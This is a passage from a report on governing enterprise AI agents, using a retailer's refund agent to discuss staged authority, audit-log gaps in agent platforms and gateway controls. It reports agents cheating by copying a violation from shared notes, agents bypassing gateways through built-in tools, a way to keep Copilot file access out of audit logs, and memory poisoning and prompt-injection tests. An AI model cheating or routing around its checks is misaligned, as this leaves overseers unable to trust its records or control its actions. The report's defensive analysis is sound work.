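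Before raising the limits, the retailer should run the agent alongside its other agents, plant a violation in their shared notes and count how many copy it. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For refunds, the software could likewise mark a complaint as resolved only after it passes an independent check. Warnings work better before the record accepts a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it.

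### Staged authority in practice

Dayos, a Singapore automation company, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
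| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolves the ticket with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Account updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair; an engineer approves it |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live systems, security and permissions | None |

Dayos assigned these tiers before launch, based on the kind of action rather than the agent's record, and will consider some automation in the top tier as safeguards improve. Sorting by action is a sensible way to begin, because a new agent has no record. Classifying access requests and password resets as fully reversible is more doubtful. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but that person may already have read the files.

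MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels need a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD has also decided that monitoring isn't enough for the highest levels, so it is building software that enforces policy while agents run, and will have it in place before enabling higher autonomy. The refund plan follows the same order, since the payment service has to enforce the limits before the agent may pay anyone.

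Neither case study gives error rates or compares staged adoption with an immediate launch, so they show that companies adopt agents in stages but not how much harm this prevents. Zheng and colleagues also describe their two deployments without such a comparison, and leave studying results across more applications to future work. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* uses an email agent to illustrate a four-stage path to autonomy, but states that this example is not an empirical evaluation.

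Thresholds for granting more authority also rest largely on judgement. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates an agent's readiness as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk and uses the score to set one of six levels of authority. It describes the weights and thresholds as design values that nobody has calibrated against outcomes. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires stricter checks at higher levels of autonomy, but presents this as a design requirement, not a finding. *The Agentic Company OS* does not settle how results should move a skill between levels.

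If the statistical assumptions hold, a retailer can calculate what it can conclude from 300 clean cases about an agent's failure rate, but it can't determine from data whether a rate of 1% is acceptable. The case for stages rests mostly on expert judgement and on the fairly strong practical argument that an agent with a $2,000 daily limit can't lose $20,000 in a day while the retailer is still learning how it fails.

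### How authority grows unnoticed

A retailer can follow this plan carefully for the first few months and then abandon it without noticing. Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes agents that began by flagging unusual transactions for people to act on. The companies relaxed the confirmation requirements because the agents were reliable, raised the limits because the business case was clear, and connected new systems for new uses. The agents ended up with far more authority, but still under controls designed for a cautious pilot. Each step was reasonable, but according to Saxena, no one ever decided to give the agents that much authority.

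Saxena bases this account on conversations with unnamed banks and payment networks, and the institute that published it offers a tool for the problem. Joshi and colleagues call the pattern authority creep and treat it as one of the main ways agents fail in practice, but they rely on Saxena's article, so they don't add independent evidence. The pattern is still plausible. If the refunds manager raises a $100 limit by 20% a month, it passes $500 after nine increases without anyone having approved a jump that large.

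One remedy is to require fresh approval based on the total change since the last full review. If the retailer requires a new review whenever the refund limit is more than 50% above its level at the last full review, the third increase, to $173, triggers one. Saxena recommends reclassifying an agent's risk whenever its authority, tools or access to data changes materially. The retailer needs to define "materially" in advance, because each team will otherwise consider its own change too small to count. A new tool should always trigger a review, even if the refund limit stays the same.

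The limit also has to be kept where people can't change it casually. Joshi and colleagues put it in a formal policy, so raising it requires authorisation and leaves a record. *The Agentic Company OS* keeps each skill's trust level in a version-controlled file that agents can't edit. An auditor can then list every increase and who made it.

Expiry dates end permissions that everyone has forgotten. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should remain justified by current evidence, which a one-time approval can't ensure. Under the refund plan, the $250 limit falls back to $100 after 90 days unless the refunds manager renews it. The renewal form should show the errors since the last approval and every change to the model, prompt and tools. Because the manager benefits from lower staff costs, somebody in compliance should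 sign it too.

An agent's authority should be easier to reduce than to increase. In *The Digital Apprentice*, a person must authorise an agent's promotion, but its autonomy is reduced automatically when quality drops. An unnecessary increase can expose customers' data, which is worse than wasting some of the clerks' time with an unnecessary reduction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

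Choosing a trigger for reducing an agent's authority means calculating how often it would be set off by chance and how quickly it would detect a real decline. Suppose the retailer checks 100 refunds a week and reduces the agent's authority if three or more are wrong. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate will trigger this rule by chance in about 1.4% of weeks, or roughly once in 16 months. If its failure rate jumps to 5%, the rule has about an 88% chance of being triggered in the first week. A single leaked address is enough to reduce the agent's authority.

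Somebody then has to do the agent's work. If clerks suddenly have to handle 500 more refunds a day at two minutes each, that adds nearly 17 hours of work, and managers will be tempted to switch the trigger off. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes reducing an agent's authority only in the category where it is failing. If the errors are all in furniture and the agent handles 40 furniture refunds a day, the clerks take on an extra 80 minutes of work a day, and the agent continues to handle all other refunds.

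## What do agent platforms supply natively, and where are the gaps?

The plan for the refund agent requires credentials, approval gates and a protected log. The agent platform may supply some of these natively, and the retailer has to build or buy the rest.

Vendors use the term "audit log" for different kinds of records. One log may contain the full text of a session, another may show only that the session took place, and a third may list changes by administrators but nothing that an agent did. Even when a platform has a feature, the retailer may not benefit from it, because nobody has switched it on or because it comes only with a more expensive plan.

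### Four systems compared

Cowork is an Anthropic agent that does office work with a user's files and applications. Anthropic's *Compliance API* and *Retrieve session transcripts* describe the records that a company can obtain for Cowork and for the coding agent Claude Code. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for personal assistants that people reach through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a protocol that many agents use to reach their tools, and its rules affect what a platform built on it will record.

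The table is current as of early December 2026, except for the OpenClaw column, which is based on a Singaporean case study from May. The table leaves out OpenAI's and Google's platforms, so it doesn't cover the whole market. "Check" means that the retailer would have to confirm the point with the vendor or in a test, not that the mechanism is missing.

| Mechanism | Cowork and Claude Code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | OpenClaw | MCP |
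|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Enterprise plan: links each session to a user and a product | File access through Copilot gets its own type of log entry | Deployer has to set up a dedicated identity | Clients should name themselves in each request |
| Permission per action | Optional: customer's own server can reject prompts | Check | Permissive by default | Servers must control access |
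| Approval gates | Claude Code: users approve steps or let the agent continue | Check | Deployer should enforce them outside the model's instructions | Clients should ask before sensitive operations |
| Log content | Enterprise plan: prompts, replies, tool calls and results | Metadata; prompts and replies need a separate tool | Deployer has to ensure that the log covers every action | Clients should log tool use; no list of fields |
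| Export and retention | Enterprise plan: export on request; six years by default for sessions on users' machines | Export available; check retention | Check | Not specified |
| Tamper protection | Anthropic holds the transcripts and gives read-only access | Check | Check | Not specified |
| Named owner | Names the user only | Check; logs administrators' changes to agents by default | Deployer has to name one | Not specified |
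| Means of stopping | Optional: rejecting further prompts | Check | Check | Clients should set time limits on tool calls |

The retailer must always appoint the accountable owner itself, because no vendor can decide which of the retailer's managers answers for refunds. A platform could still provide a field for the owner's name and prevent an agent from starting while that field is empty.

Microsoft handles one aspect of identity well. When Copilot opens a file for a user, the log contains a "CopilotInteraction" entry instead of the entry for a person opening the file, so an investigator can tell the assistant's actions from the user's. This is the practical benefit of delegation over impersonation. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, which otherwise criticises Microsoft, calls the separate entry the right choice.

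The same log records little of what the user and Copilot wrote to each other. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft designed it to hold only metadata, so an investigator has to get the prompts from Purview eDiscovery, a Microsoft tool for legal investigations. In late 2025, Microsoft also began logging administrators' work on Copilot agents by default, including deployments, updates and settings changes (Microsoft, 2025). The retailer could use those records to see who changed an agent before things went wrong.

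The access Anthropic provides is read-only, so a refunds manager can't use it to rewrite an embarrassing session. But the example record in Anthropic's documentation has no hash or signature, so an outside auditor couldn't independently verify Anthropic's copy and would have to trust it. That is still better than trusting the retailer's copy.

AWS's fixed refund workflow supplies a different part of the starting set, a manager's approval that the agent can't skip. A retailer that picks AWS for this reason still needs to find out what the log contains and how long AWS keeps it.

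### Was the gap in Cowork's records fixed?

In March 2026, Anthropic warned customers that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets a company's software retrieve its records. It told companies that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Conversations stayed on users' computers. Companies could collect some data through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, but Anthropic said this didn't replace an audit log.

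Anthropic has since closed most of the gap for customers on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced transcripts for both products, initially in beta. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the release for Claude Code sessions on developers' machines to 11 August. The transcripts only go back to when Anthropic started capturing a given customer's sessions, so a company can't use them to find out what Cowork did on its computers in March.

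Suppose a retailer's refunds clerk asks Cowork to draft fifty emails from a spreadsheet of orders, and one email contains a stranger's address. The transcript would include the clerk's request, each tool call and the text it returned, so an investigator could probably find the row with the wrong address. It would not include the model's reasoning, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) or the tool definitions. The retailer therefore has to keep its own copies of any instructions that its policies depend on.

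Anthropic also cautions that these transcripts show what a user asked Claude to do and what it returned, not what happened on the device. If the agent starts a script that sends emails, the transcript contains the command and any text the script returned to the model. To count the emails, the investigator needs the mail server's records.

Whether a session appears can depend on how the user signed in. These endpoints return transcripts of Claude Code sessions run with an Enterprise account, but not of sessions run with a key from Anthropic's developer console or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. They also omit Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud and sessions under a zero-retention agreement. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a week and 250 fall into these groups, the transcripts cover 75%, and the list of transcripts gives no sign that the other 250 exist.

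Even a captured session can lose parts that an auditor needs:

- By default, the interface cuts each tool input and each text result at 10,000 bytes. A long list of orders could easily exceed this, and the stranger's order might be in the part that is missing. The record marks the cut, and a reviewer can request up to about 1 MiB.
- Each call to the model expires separately. In organisations set up for US health privacy rules, Anthropic keeps this content for 30 days. If a session ran from 1 to 20 March, then by 10 April the calls from the first ten days would be gone, and the listed start date would have moved to about 11 March.
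- A request for one session returns the same "not found" error whether the session never existed, has expired, belongs to an organisation the key can't read or falls under zero retention.
- A company that copies new sessions regularly has to overlap its search periods by a few minutes. Otherwise, it can permanently miss a session whose last call Anthropic was still indexing.

The transcripts are still useful, and Anthropic documents their limits in unusual detail. But the retailer can't assume that switching them on will give it a complete log.

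The refund agent itself would probably not appear in them. If the retailer builds it on Claude through Anthropic's developer platform, the Compliance API covers logins, settings changes and similar events, but Anthropic states that it doesn't log interactions with the model there. The retailer could learn that an engineer had changed a workspace, but not that the agent had looked up order 5172 and paid $85. The retailer has to log those steps in its own software.

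Hyrax raises a different objection, that activity records can't confirm whether anyone properly granted the agent access. This is correct, but an access system is a better place for that evidence than a transcript. The retailer needs both, and an identifier that links them.

### A flaw in Copilot's log

Microsoft's problem was harder for customers to detect than Anthropic's, because Copilot's log seemed to be working. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving a usable audit entry. Korman then caused this deliberately by asking Copilot to leave the link to the file out of its summary.

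An employee who planned to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without appearing in the log. Employees could also have stayed out of the log by accident, since some people don't want links in a summary. Korman came across the flaw while trying to produce log entries to test Pistachio's own software.

The system probably built the log entry partly from the links in Copilot's answer and not from the file access itself. Microsoft hasn't confirmed this in Korman's account, but it would explain why a request about the wording of an answer changed the record. The equivalent mistake for the refund agent would be to log a payment only if the agent mentioned it in the email to the customer. The payment service should write the entry when the money moves, whatever the agent writes afterwards.

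Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. It rated the flaw "important" but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. It also didn't issue a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw, because when customers had nothing to install, it reserved these for more serious flaws. heise online's *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft told neither the affected customers nor the public.

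Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for the software, which it repaired without any action by customers, but much less sense for the logs, because the repair couldn't add entries for files that Copilot had opened earlier. A company that didn't know about the flaw might read an empty log as proof that nobody had opened a file. According to Pistachio, the security researcher Michael Bargury had found and disclosed the same problem about a year before, so the affected period could be long. Nobody has published a count of the missing entries.

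A retailer can test for this kind of fault without access to the vendor's code. It could ask its agent to do the same harmless task twenty times, varying the instructions (for example, by adding "don't mention the order number"), and then compare the log with the order database's records. If the database received twenty requests and the log shows only seventeen, the retailer shouldn't rely on that log to show that the agent didn't do something.

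### What MCP leaves unspecified

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. This figure overstates the number of deployments because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Even so, an omission in MCP affects many agents.

The latest specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), dated 28 July, requires servers, which provide the tools, to check inputs and control access. It recommends that clients, which connect the agent to those tools, ask users to confirm sensitive operations and "log tool usage for audit purposes". These recommendations are worded as "should", which in technical standards means that a developer may do otherwise for a good reason.

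The tool rules don't specify what that log should contain. A client could follow the recommendation by recording only the time and the name of the tool, or by recording the full input, the result, the policy decision and the person represented. The first log wouldn't show whether the lamp refund broke the price rule.

MCP's maintainers deprecated its logging feature in the July release, so new software shouldn't adopt it, although it stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the release. According to Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the feature lets a server send the client messages about its operation, but only when the client asks for them. The client may discard these messages, and they must not contain information that identifies a person. The deprecation is a smaller loss than it may seem, because a debugging tool with those rules could never have preserved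 the evidence for the leaked address.

Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that established tools already handled logging better and that the logging feature added work for every developer. The suggested replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for tools that run locally, the standard error stream. Both are reasonable places to send technical messages, but neither comes with the retailer's list of required fields.

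Tracing has improved. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a documented convention for passing OpenTelemetry trace identifiers between systems, which gives the retailer a standard way to link the log entries from one run. However, the protocol specifies the format of the identifiers but doesn't require software to pass them on. A trace also doesn't show who had the authority to approve a refund, only which step called which.

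Two other changes in the July release make a shared identifier more important. MCP no longer has sessions, so a log that grouped an agent's calls by session number needs another way to group them. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must also send the request again under a new request number. If the payment service has already paid the refund, it might treat the second request as a new refund. To prevent this, the retailer should put its own refund number in the tool's input and have the payment service reject duplicates. The refund number also links the two attempts in the log.

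In a March post on its plans, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project listed audit trails among the problems that businesses kept running into. It expected to solve most of these problems with optional extensions, so that the basic protocol wouldn't become heavier for everyone. That is a fair trade-off, since a tool that looks up the weather doesn't need a thirteen-field record of every call. The drawback is that a retailer with three tool suppliers may get three incompatible logs.

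Work on identity has moved faster than work on audit. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 22 August makes agent identity a priority and acknowledges that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. Planned work includes support for token exchange and for methods that tie a token to its holder. The roadmap doesn't list audit trails as a deliverable, although the maintainers say they may add work it doesn't mention. The protocol's list of proposals, which runs to early October, has no title about an audit log either.

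In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe credits MCP's July release with central control over which agents may reach which systems, but criticises MCP's lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is right about logging but slightly too strong about tracing, because a tracing convention now exists. A company can therefore use MCP to decide centrally that the refund agent may reach the payment service and still have no standard record of what the agent did there.

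### OpenClaw's permissive defaults

MCP lacks rules that developers might have followed. OpenClaw left more of the basic protection to the people who installed it. IMDA reported in a May 2026 case study that OpenClaw launched with limited security controls and takes considerable work to deploy safely. The case study drew on trials by Singapore's government technology and cybersecurity agencies, Microsoft and the ride-hailing company Grab.

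The concerns include gaps in access control, exposure of sensitive data and risks from third-party "skills", add-ons that give the agent new abilities. An attacker might also plant false information in the agent's stored memory. For the refund agent, a note such as "this customer always gets a full refund without a photo" could still influence payments weeks later.

IMDA advises organisations not to use unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The refund agent handles both, so the retailer would have to adapt OpenClaw by giving the agent its own identity and credentials, restricting which chat channels can reach it, and splitting the work among agents with narrow roles. IMDA also wants software outside the model to enforce approvals where possible, because the model may "forget" an instruction to ask first. Before launch, testers should attempt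 forbidden actions and confirm that the attempts fail.

IMDA tells the deployer to ensure that the log contains every action and attributes it to someone. A retailer with good engineers could do all this, and they can inspect and change the code because it is open source, but a small shop that installs OpenClaw over a weekend probably won't. The case study describes the product's launch and the state of practice in May, so anyone considering a later version should check which defaults have changed. It is good evidence of the work a deployer faces but not of how often OpenClaw causes harm, because it doesn't count incidents.

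### What a scan of six open-source projects found

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, provides a broader measurement. It uses a program called Agent Audit to scan the code of six well-known open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit checks the code for known patterns of weakness without running it. It traces data from the model into the tools, checks MCP settings and searches for exposed passwords and keys.

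The scan produced 617 findings. The program rated 269 (44%) as critical and gave 134 (22%) its highest confidence rating. About 64% concerned tools that don't check the input the model supplies.

The order database in the lamp case had a weakness of this kind, and a scanner might have flagged it before launch.

The incident could still be audited despite the weakness, because the retailer's log accurately recorded the wrong order number and the auditor traced the error from there. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. This is true only if an attacker can use the weakness to reach the log. Otherwise, security and logging are separate, and a tool can have either one without the other.

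They acknowledge that the findings measure security, not auditability. They reason that projects which neglect basic security are unlikely to have met the more demanding requirements of an audit. This is a plausible guess about developers' priorities, but a direct test would have checked each project for the fields, approvals and protection that an auditor needs.

The 617 warnings came from a program and may not all be weaknesses that somebody could exploit. We also can't tell whether 617 is high without knowing the size of each project. Six projects are a small sample, and several are research software. MLAgentBench, for example, is a benchmark for testing agents, so its developers had little reason to build an approval gate. The results are therefore weak evidence about the commercial platforms that a retailer might buy.

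Some of the researchers who wrote the paper also built the scanner Agent Audit. They report that it found three to four times as many of the known weaknesses in a prepared test as general-purpose scanners did. The general-purpose scanners found none of the faults in MCP settings, which isn't surprising given their broader purpose. Building the scanner doesn't make the researchers' findings wrong, but they also chose which patterns count as findings, so a separate team should check a sample by hand.

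### What developers disclose

A retailer that can't inspect a commercial platform's code depends largely on what the developer publishes. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, which catalogues public information about prominent agents, covers 30 of them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no third-party testing data for 23.

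Developers don't reliably disclose more about more autonomous agents. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* places 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, but developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index also found that business agents often have little autonomy while a company is designing them and considerably more once they are in use. An evaluation of the less autonomous version may therefore reveal little about the agent the company will run.

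The index's researchers corresponded with developers, and people reviewed the corrections that an AI model suggested. The counts are probably a fair picture of what was public at the time. They don't show what developers tested privately or what they tell large customers who sign confidentiality agreements.

These figures also don't measure accountability mechanisms directly. Claude Code is among the four agents with published safety evaluations, yet its sessions on developers' machines became available through the Compliance API only in August 2026. Another developer could publish no evaluations but give every customer a complete, signed log. The retailer therefore has to ask about evaluations and logs separately. For the log, it can ask for the full record of one test refund, including a blocked attempt and an approval, rather than just a description.

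## Can missing mechanisms be added from outside the platform?

A retailer whose platform lacks an approval gate or a usable log may not have to give up the platform, because it can add its own controls in four places: inside the agent's code, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the systems that receive the agent's requests, and in a central store that collects everyone's logs. These controls work only on the actions that reach them, and an agent often has more routes to the outside world than its deployer realises.

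### Four places to add a control

| Place | What it can record | What it can stop | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | Each wrapped tool call, with its input, result and session | Wrapped calls, before they run | What happens in tools that nobody wrapped |
| Gateway | Each call that passes through it | The same calls | Actions by other routes, and why the model made a call |
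| Systems the agent uses | Every request that arrives, by any route | Requests that break the system's own rules | What the agent read elsewhere, and whom it represents unless the credential names that person |
| Central log store | Whatever the other systems export | Nothing directly, because the action has already happened | Events that no system recorded |

An engineer can edit the agent's code to wrap each tool in a small program that checks calls before they run. The wrapper has access to the session as well as the call, so its log can be the most detailed of the four. But the engineer has to wrap every tool. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a paper on controls in agent frameworks, acknowledges that a call from an unwrapped tool escapes the check unless the operating system blocks it. The tool checks in OpenAI's software kit for building agents, for example, cover function tools that the developer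 defines but not hosted tools such as web search.

A gateway runs separately from the agent, so the agent can't edit the gateway's rules or log. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that holds a signed statement of the session's authority and narrows that authority whenever one agent delegates to another. If this gateway can't store its evidence, it refuses the action.

The usual weakness of a control added from outside is that the agent can get the same result another way. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway with two agent products whose built-in shell, file and web tools were left on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request. The paper suggests scanning the agent's settings for overlapping tools, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping all passwords and keys at the gateway. The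 last is the strongest, because an agent that gets around the gateway then has no credentials to use.

*Mandato* (2026) blocks the route at the tool servers, which accept connections only from the gateway's identity. If the retailer set up its payment service this way, a refund request from the agent's browser would fail.

A price check in the payment service works whichever route a request takes. It could prevent the overpayment in the lamp case, but it could not show why the overpayment happened, because the service has no record of the order lookup that went wrong. The retailer can add such checks only to systems it controls or can configure, which may exclude a courier's booking system.

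A central log store is the easiest of the four to add because the agent doesn't have to change. An operator can use it to discover that forty emails went to the wrong customers, but only after they were sent. Its records are also only as good as the exports it receives. Nian and colleagues point out that people routinely copy agents' output into reports and tickets, which removes the details of the run that produced it.

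### Why some evidence can't be added

Permissions and tool-call logs can often be added from outside the platform, because a tool call must leave the agent in a structured form, such as "refund order 5127, $30", to have any effect outside it. A gateway can read that request, compare it with a limit and store it without help from the model.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) compared simple gateways with a system that manages the agent's whole run. The two gave equivalent protection at the moment of each call, with delays below a millisecond. Only the system that managed the whole run also kept the full history of the task.

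An agent's internal steps may never pass through a system that the retailer controls. If the retailer runs the agent and rents only the model, it can route the model's traffic through a proxy and record every prompt and reply. But if the vendor runs the agent, those exchanges take place on the vendor's machines, and the retailer might learn that the agent looked up order 5172 but not that an earlier draft had the correct number.

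Sub-agents are even harder to cover from outside the platform. In *guardscope*, a framework for measuring which actions a control checks, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) find that whether a control covers a sub-agent depends on whether the sub-agent shares its parent's tool-calling software or inherits the same controls. A sub-agent in a vendor's cloud may not share that software or inherit those controls.

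Identifying the person an agent represents is a borderline case for adding mechanisms from outside the platform. In Kodathala's system, each user's message carries a signature made with that user's secret key, and every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. An email containing the words "the refunds manager approves this" therefore gives the agent no extra authority. Kodathala ran nine reconstructed incidents through this design and through a reduced version that checked only the content of calls. The full design blocked all nine, while the reduced version missed five, mostly because it couldn't distinguish an impostor from the owner. This was the designer's own test of the system's components, so it doesn't show how rival products would perform.

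The platform still has to pass the message identifier along. If a closed platform sends only a shared key with each request, the gateway can't determine whether a clerk or a customer started the run. By contrast, before an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio uses a tool, the platform can send an outside checker the user's prompt, the conversation, the tool's input and the identifiers of the agent and the user. The retailer can record all of this from outside, but only because Microsoft chose to expose it.

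### The Aegis experiment

The most complete example of an add-on is Aegis, which *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes as a firewall and audit layer. It works in two of the four places. Two lines of code in the agent's program patch the software that receives the model's replies. When the model requests a tool, the patch pauses the agent and sends the request to a gateway.

The gateway extracts all the text from the request, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares that text with 22 patterns of suspicious content and tests the request against the deployer's policies. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review, with the full input shown. It signs each decision and adds it to a hash chain.

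Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks: nine in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript, and one in Go. Yuan and colleagues evaluated it in three ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attacks | All blocked before they ran |
| 500 harmless calls | 6 false alarms (1.2%) |
| Delay over 1,000 calls | Median 8.3 ms; 95% within 14.7 ms; 99% within 23.1 ms |

The attacks included 11 attempts to smuggle commands into a database query, 11 prompt injections and eight attempts to run operating system commands. The rest were attempts to reach forbidden files, send data out or hide content in deeply nested input. Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from documented techniques and earlier benchmarks, so the test shows that Aegis recognises familiar attacks. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new attacks.

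All six false alarms were legitimate database queries containing "or" conditions, which resemble a common attack. Six in 500 is a small count, so even if the calls had been a random sample of the retailer's own, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.6%. With four tool calls for each of 2,000 daily refunds, that would be about 35 to 210 interruptions a day. The rate for a refund agent could also fall outside this range, because one of the patterns looks for personal details such as email addresses, which are common in confirmation emails.

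The delay is more reassuring, although the gateway ran locally in the test and a distant one would take longer.

The standard patterns would not have caught the lamp refund, because "$85" does not look like an attack. An added policy could compare a refund with the price only if the request contained the price, so the payment service is a better place for that check.

Nian and colleagues rate Aegis as only partly capturing responsibility, because it doesn't record the full chain of delegation. Yuan and colleagues also exclude calls made outside the patched software, so a separate browser or a vendor's sub-agent could act without Aegis recording it.

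*Auditable Agents*, which Yuan and Zhao co-wrote, cites these results as evidence that such controls are practical. The two papers therefore rely on the same set of measurements. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. The experiment is good evidence that a deployer can add call checks and a signed log with little overhead, but it gives little indication of how many harmful actions they would stop in a real business.

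### How much does a gateway cover?

Suppose the retailer's agents take 1,000 actions a day. Of these, 700 pass through the gateway, 200 use a browser built into the platform, and 100 happen in sub-agents that the vendor hosts. If the gateway never loses an entry, its log covers

700 ÷ 1,000 = 70% of actions.

The gateway received 700 requests and recorded all of them, so its dashboard shows 100%. The other 300 never reached the gateway and are not in its log. Only an independent record, such as the payment service's statement or the vendor's usage bill, would show that requests are missing.

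The actions missing from the gateway log may also be riskier, since nobody checked them. If 1% of the logged actions and 5% of the missing ones are wrong, there are 7 errors in the first group and 15 in the second. An auditor who reads the whole log would find at most 7 of the 22 errors, or 32%.

Buying a second gateway for the same traffic would leave coverage at 70%. The retailer could instead switch off the browser and provide its functions through tools behind the gateway. It could also ask the vendor to export the sub-agents' records.

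| Arrangement | Actions recorded | Actions the retailer can block |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway alone | 70% | 70% |
| Browser replaced by tools behind the gateway | 90% | 90% |
| The same, plus a complete export from the vendor | 100% | 90% |

The export fills the log but doesn't let the retailer stop a sub-agent's email before it leaves.

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. In their analysis, a plain gateway is certain to check only one of them, tool requests sent over the web protocol HTTP. A gateway that also carries local tool traffic checks three, and the permission system inside an agent's own software checks five. One route may carry most of an agent's actions, as it does for the retailer, so checking one route in 15 doesn't necessarily mean checking a fifteenth of the actions.

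Controls above the operating system all miss the same five routes by which an agent can act, including programs that keep running after the tool call ends and tasks that the agent schedules for later. Combining these controls gives the retailer more detail about the calls they already check, but they still miss those five routes.

A control in the operating system could in principle check 13 of the 15, but it records file names and network addresses without showing which tool or session they belong to. It also picks up activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. The retailer has to run the agent on a machine it controls, which rules out the vendor's sub-agents.

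In practice, the result was well below that figure. Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 test actions past ActPlane, a control of this kind, and it checked seven. The eight it missed included every tool call. The tests covered only four of the 15 routes, so most of the analysis rests on reasoning about how the systems work. The list of routes is still useful for a retailer to go through with a vendor.

### The risks of a patchwork

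Each added control brings its own records and rules, which someone has to reconcile. The gateway, the vendor's export and the payment service might each number the same run differently, so an investigator would have to match entries by time. If the gateway's clock is six seconds slow, the combined records may show a refund before the approval that another system logged, falsely suggesting a violation. The retailer should synchronise the clocks before launch and use one run identifier across all systems.

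Rules can conflict too. Suppose the platform allows refunds of up to $250, the gateway stops them at $100, and the payment service requires a manager's approval above $75. An $85 refund without that approval passes the first two and fails at the third. If every control has to agree, the strictest rule applies, which is safe but leaves staff unsure why refunds fail. Joshi and colleagues point out that software resolves conflicts in simple rule lists by the order in which it reads the rules, and they propose written rules about which authority prevails. That works within one policy system, but with three products the retailer has to keep a master list of limits and update all three together.

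A control that checks every call can also fail, so the retailer has to know what happens when it does. Copilot Studio gives the outside checker one second to respond. If no answer arrives in that time, the agent treats the action as approved. Directions on Microsoft (2025) described the same rule in November 2025, so a buyer should check whether it still applies.

Approval by default keeps customers from waiting, but it makes the check unreliable when the checker is overloaded. If 0.5% of 8,000 daily calls miss the deadline, 40 go ahead unchecked every day. An attacker might be able to get a call through just by slowing the checker down. One second is also far too short for a person to review a refund, so human approval has to happen elsewhere. For payments, the retailer needs a gateway that blocks any payment it can't confirm was approved.

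Attackers can get in through the add-on itself. A gateway that holds every credential protects them from the agent, but anyone who takes over the gateway gets them all. Kodathala cites the case of LiteLLM, software that companies can use as a gateway. Versions containing a backdoor were downloaded about 47,000 times, although they were available for only three hours.

Depending on two vendors makes updates riskier. A change to the platform might break a patch like the one Aegis uses, perhaps without an error message. Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane on only one of the three Linux kernel versions they tried. Microsoft warns in its documentation that its feature for connecting an outside checker is in preview, may change and isn't meant for live use. The retailer should therefore send a forbidden test request after every update and confirm that the gateway blocks it.

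Finally, each vendor can blame the other. If the platform sends the wrong user's identifier and the gateway approves a refund because of it, both products may have worked as their contracts describe. The retailer should specify in both contracts which fields the platform must send, what the gateway must do if one is missing, and how quickly each vendor must hand over its records after an incident. One person at the retailer should be responsible for the connection between the two products and for regularly comparing the gateway's count with the payment service's.

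### MSD's alternative

The pharmaceutical company MSD avoids some of these problems by limiting where vendors' agents can act. According to IMDA's case study, agents built into software that MSD buys stay within the vendor's own products by default and can't act freely across MSD's other data and systems.

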